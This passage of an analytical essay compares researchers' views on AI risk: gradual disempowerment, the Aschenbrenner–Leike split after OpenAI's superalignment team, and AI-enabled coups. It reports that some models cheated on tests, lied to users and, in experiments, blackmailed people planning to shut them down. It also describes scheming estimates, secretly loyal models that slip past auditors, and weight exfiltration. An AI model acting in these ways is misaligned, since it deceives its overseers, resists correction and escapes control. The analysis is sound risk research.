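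Davidson expects these pressures to concentrate power in fewer human hands, even if nobody sets out to seize it. He guesses that total disempowerment despite solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He calls his notes very rough, so the exact ratio isn't reliable.

### Who agrees about alignment?

Only some of the four stories need developers to fail at alignment:

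| Story | Does alignment have to fail? | Why people can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | The AI acts only once it can win |
| Christiano | Yes | People no longer understand or control the automated systems they depend on |
| Critch | Not for each AI | Stopping one company doesn't stop the competition |
| Kulveit and colleagues | No | Institutions no longer need people |

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky rarely gives a probability of catastrophe. In *Time* magazine in March 2023, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI under anything like current conditions is that everyone on Earth will die. Soares did give a probability in 2021, when he reviewed a report on power-seeking AI and put the chance that such AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 at more than 77%.

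In April 2023, Christiano estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, made up of 15% for AI that humans build and 7% for AI that those systems later build. He also estimated a 46% chance that humanity will irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete. That total consists of the 22% for takeover, 9% for extinction from other causes, such as more destructive wars, and 15% for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia. He warned that his figures changed from day to day and that readers shouldn't treat them as precise.

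These estimates cover different events and periods, but differences in definition can't explain a gap as large as the one between 22% and "the most likely result." Yudkowsky and Christiano describe loss of control differently partly because they disagree about alignment, so comparing them can't show why researchers who agree about alignment rank the risks differently. Misaligned takeover accounts for slightly less than half of the probability Christiano gives to an irreversibly bad future.

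Yudkowsky and Critch look more alike because both take human extinction very seriously, but they fear different causes. Yudkowsky's scenario depends on developers being unable to reliably align a superintelligence. Critch's could happen even if they can, because each company's AI may do what the company asks while competition between companies causes the harm. In a 2020 essay, Critch had already urged researchers to think more about settings with many people and many AIs. His fear of competing companies would make sense whether he thought aligning a single AI was very hard or fairly easy.

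### How quickly will AI improve?

Christiano says the speed of AI progress is one of his cruxes, and that if AI improves fast enough, his expectations start to look more like the stereotype he rejects. His scenario depends on companies, police forces and armies having time to adopt AI widely. If an AI became vastly more capable within weeks inside one company, the same basic problems would arise in that company's laboratory before the rest of the world had adopted it.

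In 2018, Christiano defined a "slow takeoff" as one in which world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years, so even a slow takeoff would be a huge upheaval. Yudkowsky, who debated the question with Christiano in 2021, thinks AI could go from having a modest effect on the economy to having overwhelming power without such a stage.

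Yudkowsky thinks a modest change in design might produce a sudden jump in AI ability, partly because of how humans differ from chimpanzees. Human brains are only a few times larger and have a similar basic design, but humans have built cities and gone to the moon. Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for skill with technology. AI companies try to make each new system more useful than the last, so they should find most of the improvements earlier and in smaller steps. That seems a good reason to expect fairly steady progress while humans do the research, but it is less reassuring once AI does the research, because several small steps could then follow one another within days.

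According to *Why do we need social singularity?*, accounts of gradual disempowerment, despite their differences, all assume that AI keeps advancing without interruption while people lose influence. A sudden jump would contradict that assumption, and so might a long halt in AI research.

Even a gradual loss of control may take only a few years. Mowshowitz cites a summary by Benjamin Todd that suggests five to ten years, and thinks people could pass the point of no return even sooner. He also quotes David Dalrymple, who estimated that an irrecoverable loss of control was one to five years away, but that extinction was ten to twenty years away because robots are hard to build. In Dalrymple's version, people irrecoverably lose control through economic competition or psychological manipulation, without anyone having to die.

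Speed also affects which work should come first. Davidson thinks people can leave much of the work on gradual disempowerment until later, when they will understand it better and can use powerful AI to help. Takeovers and coups may leave no time to respond, so preparing for them is more urgent. Mowshowitz likes the idea of asking an aligned AI to solve the problem, but he wouldn't rely on it. People may make irreversible decisions, such as releasing very powerful AI to the public, before they have an aligned AI to ask.

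### Are many AIs safer than one?

The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that AI systems in China and the United States would plot together against humans, and he expects lasting checks and balances instead. That would be a good answer to a scenario in which all the AIs join forces, but Mowshowitz replies that gradual disempowerment doesn't require them to cooperate. He argues that competition between AIs makes owners give them more freedom, and that a balance of power among AIs needn't protect humans, just as checks and balances between people have never done much for monkeys.

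Cowen's answer to Yudkowsky's story may still hold if rival AIs are roughly equal and some of them protect people. So people who expect many competing AIs have some reason to worry less about a single takeover and more about the companies Critch describes, while those who expect one AI to pull far ahead have reason to worry mainly about the takeover.

### Would an aligned AI warn its user?

The LessWrong discussion of "Gradual Disempowerment" is a closer match. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, saw perhaps a 20% chance that AIs able to replace humans would scheme, that is, pretend to be aligned while pursuing hidden aims. If they didn't scheme, he saw perhaps a 10% chance that they would still lie outrageously or falsify measurements despite some effort to prevent it. Together these give a 28% chance of one or the other (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10), so he was not very optimistic about alignment.

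Still, Roger doubted that all humans would gradually lose power. He expected that developers could probably prevent AIs from lying blatantly, that societies wouldn't give AIs strong property rights before aligning them, and that countries would avoid an all-out global war. Owners and politicians would then still know what their AIs were doing and could change course. He thought power was much more likely to end up with a few humans, or with plainly misaligned AIs. He asked for a concrete story in which each step was plausible and the shareholders, dictators and corrupt politicians lost their power too.

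One of the paper's authors replied that developers would probably stop blatant lying, but didn't consider this a crux. Much of the harm companies do today comes from ruthless competition and from statements that are true but misleading. A chief executive who notices a harmful practice can stop it at one company, but not if all its rivals continue. AIs might not need legal rights to gain power, because people under pressure would let them make decisions anyway. The author named this as the condition most likely to fail first.

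The two agree that developers can probably prevent blatant lying, but they disagree about whether preventing it protects people. This is a partial match under the standard for comparing two researchers because the author gave no odds of scheming or takeover.

Another commenter also used 20% as the chance of scheming. He put the chance of a direct takeover at about 10% after precautions, but gave around 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration or a loss of democracy. That 40% includes the concentration of human power that Roger also fears, so the two may disagree much less than they seem to.

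Greenblatt, who puts misaligned takeover at about 35%, argued more generally that aligned AIs would protect people. He assumed that developers could align each AI with one person at little extra cost. People would then ask their AIs what was likely to happen, and if an AI said that a certain form of government would leave humans powerless, they would choose another. Some might ignore the warning, but he couldn't see why all the shareholders, board members and officials would, when their own power was at stake. They wouldn't need to cooperate, because each could let an AI look after their wealth and influence.

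Steven Byrnes, another researcher in the discussion, gave reasons to doubt that people would listen to AI advisers. Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls in Venezuela, and they would have advised against them. He either didn't ask or didn't follow such advice, and he might have ignored a superintelligent adviser too. Some problems also require almost everyone to listen. If half the decision-makers let their AIs negotiate an end to a dangerous race and the other half refuse, the race continues.

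Competition could also put people who stay in control at a disadvantage. A critic predicted to Greenblatt that a group that insists on keeping its humans in control would lose to one that doesn't. Greenblatt thought the main question was whether staying in control would set a group back once or keep putting it further behind. In an invented example, both groups start with equal resources. If the careful group loses a fifth of its resources once and then grows as fast as the other, it keeps 44% of the total. If its resources instead shrink by a tenth each year relative to the other group's, its share drops to 11% after 20 years and to 0.5% after 50.

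In a separate discussion of Mowshowitz's defence, Greenblatt suggested that the paper's authors expected disempowerment even if everyone had a loyal AI and kept control of their property. One of them confirmed this but wasn't certain of it. That author's view depended mainly on whether collective problems become easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter. If several small states in an arms race all had superhuman AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate peace. But they might also invent cleverer ways to make threats, or a state with less capable diplomats might refuse any deal it couldn't fully understand.

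Greenblatt's argument is convincing about the people at the top. A president or major shareholder with a loyal, superintelligent adviser would have the motive and the means to keep power, and the paper's defenders don't fully explain why every such person would fail. The argument gives much less reason to think everyone else would keep theirs. Greenblatt accepted that power might become extremely unequal and didn't think the typical person should find his view reassuring.

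The answer also depends on whom AI systems are aligned to. One of the paper's authors pointed out that organisations, rather than individuals, develop and use most AI, and doubted that today's systems are aligned to individual people at all. Greenblatt agreed that people would be in trouble if developers aligned every AI to an organisation's mission. A ministry's AI might follow the ministry's rules exactly while both the minister and the public lost control over it.

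Davidson tried to give the concrete story Roger had asked for. He imagines about twenty leading AI companies, several rival power blocs, and AIs that are slightly misaligned but don't seek power. People who use these AIs freely gain an advantage over people who don't, and they adopt beliefs that justify it, such as the belief that AIs deserve their own resources. Most choose AIs that flatter them and play down the long-term danger. Those who want truthful AIs start fewer companies, and humanity's share of the world's resources shrinks even though nobody seizes anything.

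Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected, but doubts that alignment would stay middling. Millions of superintelligent AIs would be working on alignment, each thinking more than a hundred times as fast as a person. They might soon fix the remaining flaws if they were honest enough to make progress, and if they sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary misaligned takeover.

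He also thinks the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either rely on misalignment or leave some humans in power. Someone replied to his notes that this depends on what "aligned" means. His claim may be true if an aligned AI has to carry out humanity's considered wishes, but not if it only has to do what its developer wants. Under the second definition, even some of the AIs in Davidson's story could count as aligned, because their developers would have meant them to be flattering and hard to give up.

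## Why did Aschenbrenner and Leike set different priorities?

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Jan Leike worked on the same team at OpenAI and on the same plan for aligning superintelligence. Both thought that current methods would fail and that people could find better ones. They left within weeks of each other in spring 2024 and then pursued different priorities. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, in which he urged the United States to guard its AI against Chinese spies and stay ahead of China. Leike resigned because he thought OpenAI was neglecting safety, and he continued doing alignment research at its competitor Anthropic.

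### The superalignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. The team gave itself four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people, and OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured as of July 2023. About twenty people worked on the team at first.

Leike explained the plan in more detail to Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). It had four steps:

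1. Take an AI that is roughly as good at alignment research as a human. Leike expected others to build one whether or not his team helped.
2. Align it well enough to trust its research.
3. Run a huge number of copies and have them work out how to align a slightly more capable model.
4. Use that model to align the next one, and repeat until the models are superintelligent.

Leike wanted to automate nearly all of the team's research. He said that if AI did 99% of the tasks, the team could produce about a hundred times as much research.

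In December 2023 the team published a paper on "weak-to-strong generalisation", which Aschenbrenner and Leike both co-wrote. People supervising a superintelligence would be like a weak model supervising a strong one, so the researchers trained large models on the answers of much smaller ones to see whether the large models would copy the mistakes or do the task as intended. They compared the small model's score with the score the large model gets when trained on correct answers, and measured how much of that gap the large model closed when trained on the small model's answers. In a hypothetical example, a small model scores 60%, and a large one scores 90% when trained on correct answers and 81% when trained on the small model's answers. The large model has closed 21 of the 30 points, or 70% of the gap. Aschenbrenner writes in *Situational Awareness* that the real models closed some of the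 gap but certainly not all of it.

The team lasted less than a year. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a major reason was a memo he had shared with board members, warning that the company couldn't keep foreign spies out. OpenAI denied that his warnings had led to his dismissal. Sutskever and Leike left in May, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the computing power OpenAI promised.

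### How far do they agree?

Aschenbrenner and Leike both start from the same weakness in human feedback, which is that it relies on people being able to tell good work from bad. Leike gave Wiblin the example of people correcting an AI's code. They want the AI to learn not to write bugs, but it might learn not to write bugs that people notice, and the training data would look the same either way. If the AI then tried to plant a backdoor, it would already have had a lot of training in what its reviewers miss.

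Both also call the problem solvable. Aschenbrenner describes himself as a strong optimist who has argued against the pessimists and against pausing AI development. Leike told Filan he was 85% confident that some version of the team's plan would align superintelligence, up from about 60% a year earlier. In January 2026 he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been more optimistic, although he still called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem.

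Aschenbrenner and Leike also share some of their reasons. Both argue that it is easier to judge work than to do it. Aschenbrenner might take months or years to write a paper, but he can tell whether someone else's is any good in a couple of hours. He adds that this advantage has limits, since GPT-3 couldn't reliably catch a misbehaving GPT-4. Leike is also reassured by how much language models have learned about people. He once expected to align agents that were trained on computer games and had learned little about human morality. A language model has already learned what people want, so the remaining problem is to make it care. Leike compared the danger to a very competent sociopath, who understands exactly what others want and decides not to do it.

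Aschenbrenner and Leike both rely on AI to do most of the alignment research, because people couldn't keep up with an intelligence explosion. They differ on how capable the first AI researchers will be. Leike expects them to be about as good as humans, and argues that alignment researchers will be able to follow their work because it's their own field. Aschenbrenner expects AI to improve unevenly, so that by the time it matches human researchers at its weakest skill, it may already be submitting a million lines of code in a programming language it invented. People would then have to align a partly superhuman system before they could get any help from it.

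Aschenbrenner and Leike disagree less about the speed of AI progress than their statements suggest. Aschenbrenner (2024) thought that hundreds of millions of automated researchers could fit a decade of progress in algorithms into one year. By the end of that year, AI might have an entirely different design and no longer reason in words people can read. Leike told Filan that a fast takeoff was "reasonably likely", although he pointed out that training a large new model takes months. In 2026 he wrote that the transition to an automated alignment researcher looked "pretty continuous", but he was describing progress up to that point, whereas Aschenbrenner's year begins once AI can do the research. Leike also wrote that AI had begun to improve itself and that people might not have much time left to solve alignment.

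Their statements sort as follows under the questions used for Hubinger and Greenblatt:

| Question | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Leike, 2023–2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's models | Human feedback works very well | Models became much better aligned during 2025 | Agree |
| AI that does alignment research | Superhuman at some tasks from the start | About human level, so people can check it | Differ somewhat |
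| Superintelligence | Unsolved but solvable | Unsolved but solvable | Agree |
| Effort | A few dozen serious researchers, far too few | A tiny field that needs many more people | Agree |
| Enough time? | Perhaps less than a year | Perhaps not much | Similar worry |
| Outcome | No odds in his chapter on alignment | 10–90% for a very bad outcome from AI | Gap |

Aschenbrenner and Leike are a partial match, though a closer one than Hubinger and Greenblatt. The match is weak in the last row of the table. The dates also weaken it, because Leike had seen a year and a half more of AI progress when he wrote his 2026 essay, and Aschenbrenner, who has since founded an investment fund, may have changed his mind.

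Neither man's figures give a value for *m*, the probability of misaligned takeover. Leike's 85% leaves a 15% chance that his plan fails, but someone might succeed with another plan, or a company might ignore a plan that works. When Wiblin asked for his probability of doom, Leike said the question wasn't very useful, but agreed that he would probably give the same range as Wiblin, 10% to 90%. If a power grab is as bad as a misaligned takeover, someone who put *m* at 10% would rank the power grab first if its probability, given obedient AI, exceeded 11%, while someone who put *m* at 90% would always rank misaligned takeover first.

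### What the next two years showed

Like Hubinger, Aschenbrenner was especially worried about reinforcement learning on long tasks, and he wanted developers to avoid it for as long as possible. They didn't, and by early 2025 Leike was nervous too. Some of the first models with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests or lied to users, and in experiments most would blackmail people who planned to shut them down. Leike wrote a memo about it for his colleagues at Anthropic.

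He now thinks the memo aged badly. Anthropic tests its models with an AI auditor that tries to provoke them into misbehaving, for example by telling a model that it will be shut down unless it harms someone. A separate AI judges the transcript. On this test, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May. The kind of misbehaviour seen in the blackmail experiments had fallen to almost zero by September and stayed there. Leike was struck by how simple the remedies were, mostly extra training examples and rewards.

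That is real evidence against the most pessimistic view of reinforcement learning. But it comes from Leike's company, which used the same test to guide its training, and he calls the test very imperfect. The test also measures flagrant misbehaviour rather than the careless work that Greenblatt complained about in Opus 4.5. Leike's essay partly supports that complaint. His team spent much of 2025 looking for ways to supervise AI on hard tasks with no clear right answer, and he admits they made little progress.

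Alignment research is itself such a task, which is a problem for the plan both men share. Leike answers that researchers can measure progress in many parts of the field, for example by the share of the gap closed in weak-to-strong experiments, and that AI can work on those parts first. A commenter on his essay replied that poor judgment could affect any part of the research, including the choice of what to measure. Human scientists correct one another because they make different mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, with nobody independent to notice them.

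AI tools were also still well short of the automated researcher. Leike had told Filan he was aiming for a hundredfold increase in output or more. In an informal poll around the time Opus 4.5 came out, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools. If a team cut by 25% gets as much done with the tools as the full team would without them, each person is getting about a third more done.

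In a footnote, Leike points out a drawback of his good news. If developers can easily make a model behave well, they can just as easily make it behave badly. He thinks an equally capable "evil version of Claude" would be fairly simple to produce.

### What Aschenbrenner fears more

In a footnote, Aschenbrenner says he doubts that misalignment is the biggest AI risk. He worries most about the general upheaval when superintelligence arrives, including new weapons of mass destruction, destructive wars and "unknown unknowns". He adds that, given history, people should not underrate authoritarianism, because superintelligence might let authoritarians dominate for billions of years.

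In the footnote, Aschenbrenner ranks upheaval first and misalignment below it. He doesn't specify whether lasting authoritarian rule ranks above or below misalignment, and he doesn't mention China, although the essay has chapters on it. "China first" therefore describes much of his policy advice better than it describes his ranking of risks.

The break-even model also doesn't cover his greatest fear, a war fought with new weapons. Such a war could kill billions of people even if every AI obeyed its owner and nobody ruled the world. A low estimate of *m* would make misalignment less frightening, but it wouldn't explain why he fears war more than a power grab.

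Aschenbrenner also considers misalignment a serious risk. He imagines superintelligent systems running the armed forces and at some point conspiring to cut humans out, "whether suddenly or gradually". He writes that aligning them during an intelligence explosion sounds terrifying, and he accuses AI companies of never having shown much willingness to make major sacrifices for safety.

### From locked laboratories to time for safety

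China matters to Aschenbrenner partly because of what it could do to alignment research. His argument runs through several chapters:

1. American AI companies protect their secrets about as well as an ordinary technology start-up does, which won't stop the spies of a major state.
2. China can already steal ideas for better algorithms. Later it could steal the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, of an AI that can do AI research.
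3. With those weights, China could start its own intelligence explosion. An American lead of one or two years could shrink to a month or two, or disappear.
4. With rivals so close, neither side would dare to slow down, even if its AI showed signs of misalignment.

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner writes that every month of lead will matter for safety. A country that is well ahead can use part of its lead for safety, for instance by pausing for six months to investigate a warning sign. Theft would reduce that lead and put a powerful AI in the hands of people who don't have to follow American safety rules. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a reader's summary of his essay, American safety work would then be mostly irrelevant.

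Someone who ranks misalignment first could accept this whole argument. They might have more reason to care about security than Aschenbrenner does, because many security measures also make it harder for an AI to escape. Aschenbrenner recommends an air-gapped cluster, a group of computers with no connection to outside networks, to protect against an AI that tries to copy itself elsewhere. Leike told Filan about a similar danger, in which a model persuades an engineer to download its weights and send them somewhere.

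Aschenbrenner's argument depends on how China would behave. He assumes that China will compete seriously once its leaders understand what is at stake, whatever Americans say. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique from July 2024, objects that presenting AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world he describes. If the critique is right, his advice could leave less time for safety work, because China might have moved slowly but would now start to race.

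The case for Aschenbrenner's priorities also depends on timing. In *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), Trent Kannegieter questioned the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's claim that AI would soon match people at complex knowledge work. If AI takes decades to reach that level, a lead of one or two years today matters little, and anything spies steal now will be obsolete long before it could be used to start an intelligence explosion.

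Events have supported only part of the essay. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Philipp Dubach checked its dated forecasts and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Aschenbrenner had expected governments to tighten security as AI improved, but Dubach points to commercial deals and looser export controls. If anything, this means the United States has done less to protect its lead than Aschenbrenner thought it would, which doesn't refute his argument about spies.

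### What Leike left to other people

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on X on 17 May 2024. He had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities for some time, and his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote. He wanted the company to spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models. His list of areas that needed this effort began with security, ahead of superalignment, and also included confidentiality. So he and Aschenbrenner agreed that OpenAI should protect its secrets better.

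Leike hadn't treated misalignment as the only danger in 2023 either. Wiblin asked him what humanity should do if the superalignment plan failed, and he named several problems that would remain even if it succeeded:

- Technology companies might decide on their own which values AI should follow, without any democratic say.
- People might misuse AI, although Leike thought an aligned system would refuse to help if it could.
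- AI might give still more power to people who are already powerful.
- Someone else might build an unaligned AI.
- Companies with perfectly obedient AI might pursue profit so effectively that everything else people value, such as clean air, suffers.

The last of these resembles Critch's story about companies that nobody can stop. Leike compared it to global warming, which continues although people understand the cause and nobody wants the result. He described the same danger to Filan as a world where AI serves corporations well and all the economic figures look good, but the corporations don't serve people.

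Leike listed these problems in no particular order. In the two interviews and the 2026 essay, he neither ranks the risks from AI nor mentions China. His closest remark, made to Wiblin, is that rules on dangerous AI would have to apply worldwide and not just in a few countries, though he adds that he isn't personally working on that. These texts show what Leike chose to work on, but not what he fears most. Aschenbrenner has partly ranked the risks, but without a ranking from Leike, the documented difference between them is in what they prioritize in their work.

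### China or a billion dollars a week

The best clue to why Aschenbrenner and Leike set different priorities is a scenario they both describe. Developers have built a very capable AI that is probably aligned. Its test results look good, but nobody fully trusts the tests. Waiting would be safer, but the developers are under pressure not to wait.

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, China has just stolen the model's weights and is starting its own intelligence explosion. In the scenario Leike described to Filan, the company would earn a billion dollars a week by releasing the model, but some experts are still worried. The company delays the release week after week while the experts run more tests. The results are inconclusive, and the pressure to release the model grows.

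The two versions call for different remedies. Leike wanted much better ways to measure alignment, because he didn't think anyone would want to release an AI that they knew planned to take over. Better measurements would perhaps help less in Aschenbrenner's version. A company that sees clear proof of danger has good reason to give up a few weeks' revenue, but a government that expects a rival to rule the world might take the risk anyway, especially if it thinks the rival will. Aschenbrenner therefore wanted to prevent that situation by securing the model weights and keeping a long lead over rivals.

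Both kinds of pressure can limit the same delay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that developers need nine extra months to align their next model. China is eighteen months behind, the nearest American competitor is three months behind, and the company's managers will accept a delay of one month. The developers then get one month. Better security would protect the lead over China but wouldn't give them more time, because the managers' limit is shorter than that lead. If each week of delay cost a billion dollars, the full nine months would cost about 39 billion dollars. If China stole the weights, however, even managers willing to accept a long delay might feel they had no time at all.

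Each man had experienced one of these limits directly. Aschenbrenner had warned OpenAI's board about spies, and Leike had competed with the company's products for computing power. Each also knew about the other's problem. Leike told Wiblin that if OpenAI stopped, its competitors might carry on, and if they stopped too, new start-ups would appear. To deal with competition at home, Aschenbrenner proposed that the US government take over the leading AI laboratories, which assumes that American checks and balances would hold. Leike preferred safety reviews, regulation and perhaps an international agency like the one for nuclear energy. In 2023 he also put some trust in OpenAI's nonprofit board, which could block a profitable release. A few months later that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and had to take him back within days.

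If Aschenbrenner came to think that commercial pressure would use up the time for alignment well before China could, he would have good reason to focus less on spies and more on the companies. Leike would have a similar reason to change his focus if he became convinced that China was about to steal the weights. Their work priorities therefore plausibly depend on what they think threatens the time for alignment. Aschenbrenner's ranking of the risks doesn't clearly depend on this, since new weapons and wars would frighten him whichever pressure came first.

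They may also disagree about how bad a lasting autocracy would be. Aschenbrenner considers consequences over billions of years, while Leike says only that he wants a future in which people flourish and that avoiding extinction isn't enough. If Aschenbrenner decided that an AI-powered dictatorship would collapse within a century, he would worry less about authoritarians. He would still rank war first and want a long lead, because even a race against a harmless government would leave less time for alignment. His view of autocracy therefore strengthens his case on China, but the case doesn't depend on it.

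A simpler explanation for Leike's priorities is division of labour. He had worked on human feedback since before it was widely known, and he gave both interviews partly to recruit machine learning engineers, so he talked about engineering, while Aschenbrenner was writing about national strategy. When Wiblin's listeners kept asking about policy, Leike said that he would love to see others solve those problems but wasn't working on them himself. He also argued that one more person could make a much larger difference in alignment than in making AI more capable, because so few people worked on alignment. These would be good reasons to stay in alignment research even if he privately worried more about a dictator using AI than about misaligned AI.

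## Which is the greater danger, a foreign autocracy or a coup at home?

Aschenbrenner wanted the US government to take over the leading AI companies, partly so that China couldn't catch up. Tom Davidson worries that a president with that much control over AI could use it to end democracy. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, fears the Chinese government most and democracies with powerful AI second. All three think people can probably align advanced AI, and they fear a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow.

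When a foreign autocracy and a coup at home both require obedient AI, alignment difficulty cancels out of the break-even model. A person's ranking of the two dangers then depends on their beliefs about armies, courts and the gap between the United States and China.

### How closely do they agree about alignment?

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says developers have already seen models deceive, blackmail and cheat, so he rejects the view that AI won't turn on anyone because it is trained to follow instructions. He also thinks people who say training will inevitably produce AI that seeks power mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. In his experience, models don't pursue one goal single-mindedly but draw on many humanlike personas, much as Hubinger describes.

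Amodei concludes that misalignment is a real risk, though not inevitable "or even probable, from first principles". Training is so complicated that it probably contains many traps, some of which may only show up once AI is more powerful than people. He is optimistic that better training, tools for looking inside models, monitoring and new laws can deal with the problem, but he worries about companies that behave irresponsibly.

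When an interviewer asked Amodei for his P(doom) in September 2025, he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25% (Axios, *Amodei on AI*, 2025). Journalists were still citing the figure a year later, for example in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Like Greenblatt's 50%, the 25% probably covers more than misaligned takeover, so Amodei's *m* could be much lower.

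In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson estimated about a 10% chance of an AI takeover and about the same chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, though he called his estimate "very made up". Aschenbrenner gives no odds in his chapter on alignment, but he considers the problem solvable.

This is only a partial match on alignment difficulty. All three think the problem is hard but solvable, but only Davidson has given a probability of misaligned takeover. Amodei would agree with him exactly if he attributed two fifths of the 25% to it. The missing estimates matter little for comparing a foreign autocracy with a coup at home.

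### How AI could replace the people a coup needs

Davidson's account of ordinary coups comes from *Seizing Power*, a book by Naunihal Singh. Soldiers don't want to fight their own comrades, so in a crisis most join whoever seems to be winning. Plotters therefore capture a radio station, announce that the senior generals support them, and occupy important buildings. If nobody objects, the announcement starts to come true. Davidson told AXRP that a tenth of the military might be enough if the rest do nothing.

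Plotters also need people to cooperate after a coup. In Ghana, one military government became so unpopular that it handed power back to a more democratic one. Davidson thinks AI would weaken this defence, because rulers could use it to replace people who refused to work for them.

Mature democracies rarely have military coups, since soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. These democracies are more vulnerable to an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power one at a time. Venezuela had been a healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 many observers considered it authoritarian.

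In *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for Forethought, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that the three ways they identify to avoid needing human supporters would make both kinds of coup easier.

In the simplest case, AI is openly loyal to a leader. One of their scenarios begins during a crisis with a rival power, when an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The president insists that the robots obey the commander-in-chief. Developers train them to follow both the law and the president, but nobody specifies which comes first. The robots then carry out some illegal orders, and the president can use them for a coup.

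This plan needs neither secrecy nor brilliant strategy. Davidson suspects that American law might allow it, because the people who wrote the Constitution meant to limit the president's control of the army but didn't anticipate robots. Writing better instructions for the robots would be hard. For example, during a constitutional crisis, a robot might have to decide whether to accept the president's or a court's interpretation of the law.

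The head of an AI company can't openly demand that the army obey them, so they would need hidden loyalties. Forethought explains how these could spread:

1. The company replaces its researchers with AI that follows the chief executive's instructions.
2. The chief executive tells this AI to make the next model secretly loyal to them.
3. That model passes the loyalty on to later models. Outside auditors miss it because their own AI is much weaker.
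4. The army uses these models to design and run its weapons.
5. The chief executive orders the weapons to seize power.

Nobody could easily give an AI a secret loyalty today. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but this took a lot of technical work, and the deception was basic and easy to find. Davidson sees further obstacles even with better AI. Someone might keep a copy of the model and discover the loyalty years later with a new test. An army would also use hundreds of specialised systems, and the company's AI would have to make enough of them controllable without the contractors noticing.

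Daniel Filan suggested another obstacle. An executive who has just taught an AI to hide its loyalties might worry that it was hiding some of its own. Davidson accepted that companies worried about misalignment would hesitate to spread such an AI through the army, but he expects that many won't be very worried. He also thinks hidden loyalties will become possible before AI can scheme successfully by itself. A scheming AI has to work out alone how to pass every test, whereas a million AI researchers could help train a secretly loyal one to pass them.

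The third way is exclusive access to AI much more capable than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Once AI does the research, a few months could mean an enormous difference in ability. Companies may also have good safety reasons to keep the most dangerous models away from the public and most employees, while the chief executive or senior officials demand full access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a company could probably afford to run millions or even billions of copies of an AI as efficient as the human brain.

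A small group with that advantage might hack the army's robots or secretly build weapons in automated factories. Davidson is less sure that a president with exclusive access could succeed without first getting loyal AI into the army. That depends on how much a superintelligence could achieve with a few factories. He thinks the president would more likely ask the superintelligence how to get loyal robots.

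### Is a coup as serious a risk as misaligned takeover?

Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that coups were perhaps the second most important AI risk, after AI takeover. Far fewer people work on coups, so he thinks an extra person could do more good there. He would still see a strong case for the work even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover.

He ranks coups above terrorist attacks with AI-designed diseases, although he hadn't studied that comparison in depth. Few people want to kill everyone, and almost everybody with power wants to stop them. But many people want more power, and some of them already control the leading AI companies and governments.

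His 10% estimate for a coup in the United States combines several guesses. He thinks it fairly likely that only a few companies will have superintelligence and that their leaders will want somewhat more power. He is less sure that anyone would do something as extreme as creating a hidden loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested 40% for each of these two steps, which gives 16%, and treated the result as roughly 10%. He also wondered whether the total should be higher, since either a president or a company could stage the coup. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one coup would be 19%.

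At 10% each, the two risks tie in the break-even model if they are equally bad. At 19%, the coup would rank first. Davidson's ranking by importance is therefore very close, especially as he leans towards thinking that human rule would be worse than AI rule. His work priority depends much less on these numbers because it is based on how few people work on coups.

### Losing democracy without a coup

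Hadshar, who helped write the coup report, told Qureshi in December 2025 about a slower route in which three processes reinforce one another: some people deliberately seize power, others grow so rich that they no longer need anyone's labour, and the world changes too fast for people to follow without relying on AI, which may be biased.

Today even a billionaire can't easily turn money into work, because people have particular skills, refuse some jobs and are hard to organise in very large numbers. The owner of an AI system could buy more computing power and run more copies of it. They could then use the profits to run still more copies, so wealth and power would increase each other much faster than they do now.

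In Hadshar's example, the United States still holds elections. Small groups inside the parties choose the candidates using biased AI from big technology companies, so the candidates tend to approve of what those companies do. Most people have no job and vote for whoever promises the best payments. They're getting richer, so most don't object. A few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and shape what people believe.

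Qureshi found it hard to see why people would give up political rights they had fought for. Hadshar expects them to keep the vote but thinks it will stop mattering. She accepts that nearly everyone outside the small group would lose out, which gives them a strong reason to resist. But they may not notice in time, and unemployment or a war may distract them. Some people powerful enough to resist may also be making too much money to want to.

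Hadshar's story ends with some humans firmly in charge, unlike the one Kulveit and colleagues tell. She also agreed with Qureshi that deliberate plotters were more worrying than impersonal pressures, and she expected some people to plot. So her slow route isn't completely separate from a coup. A person or group might gain most of their power legally and use force only at the end, or never.

### Whom does Amodei fear most?

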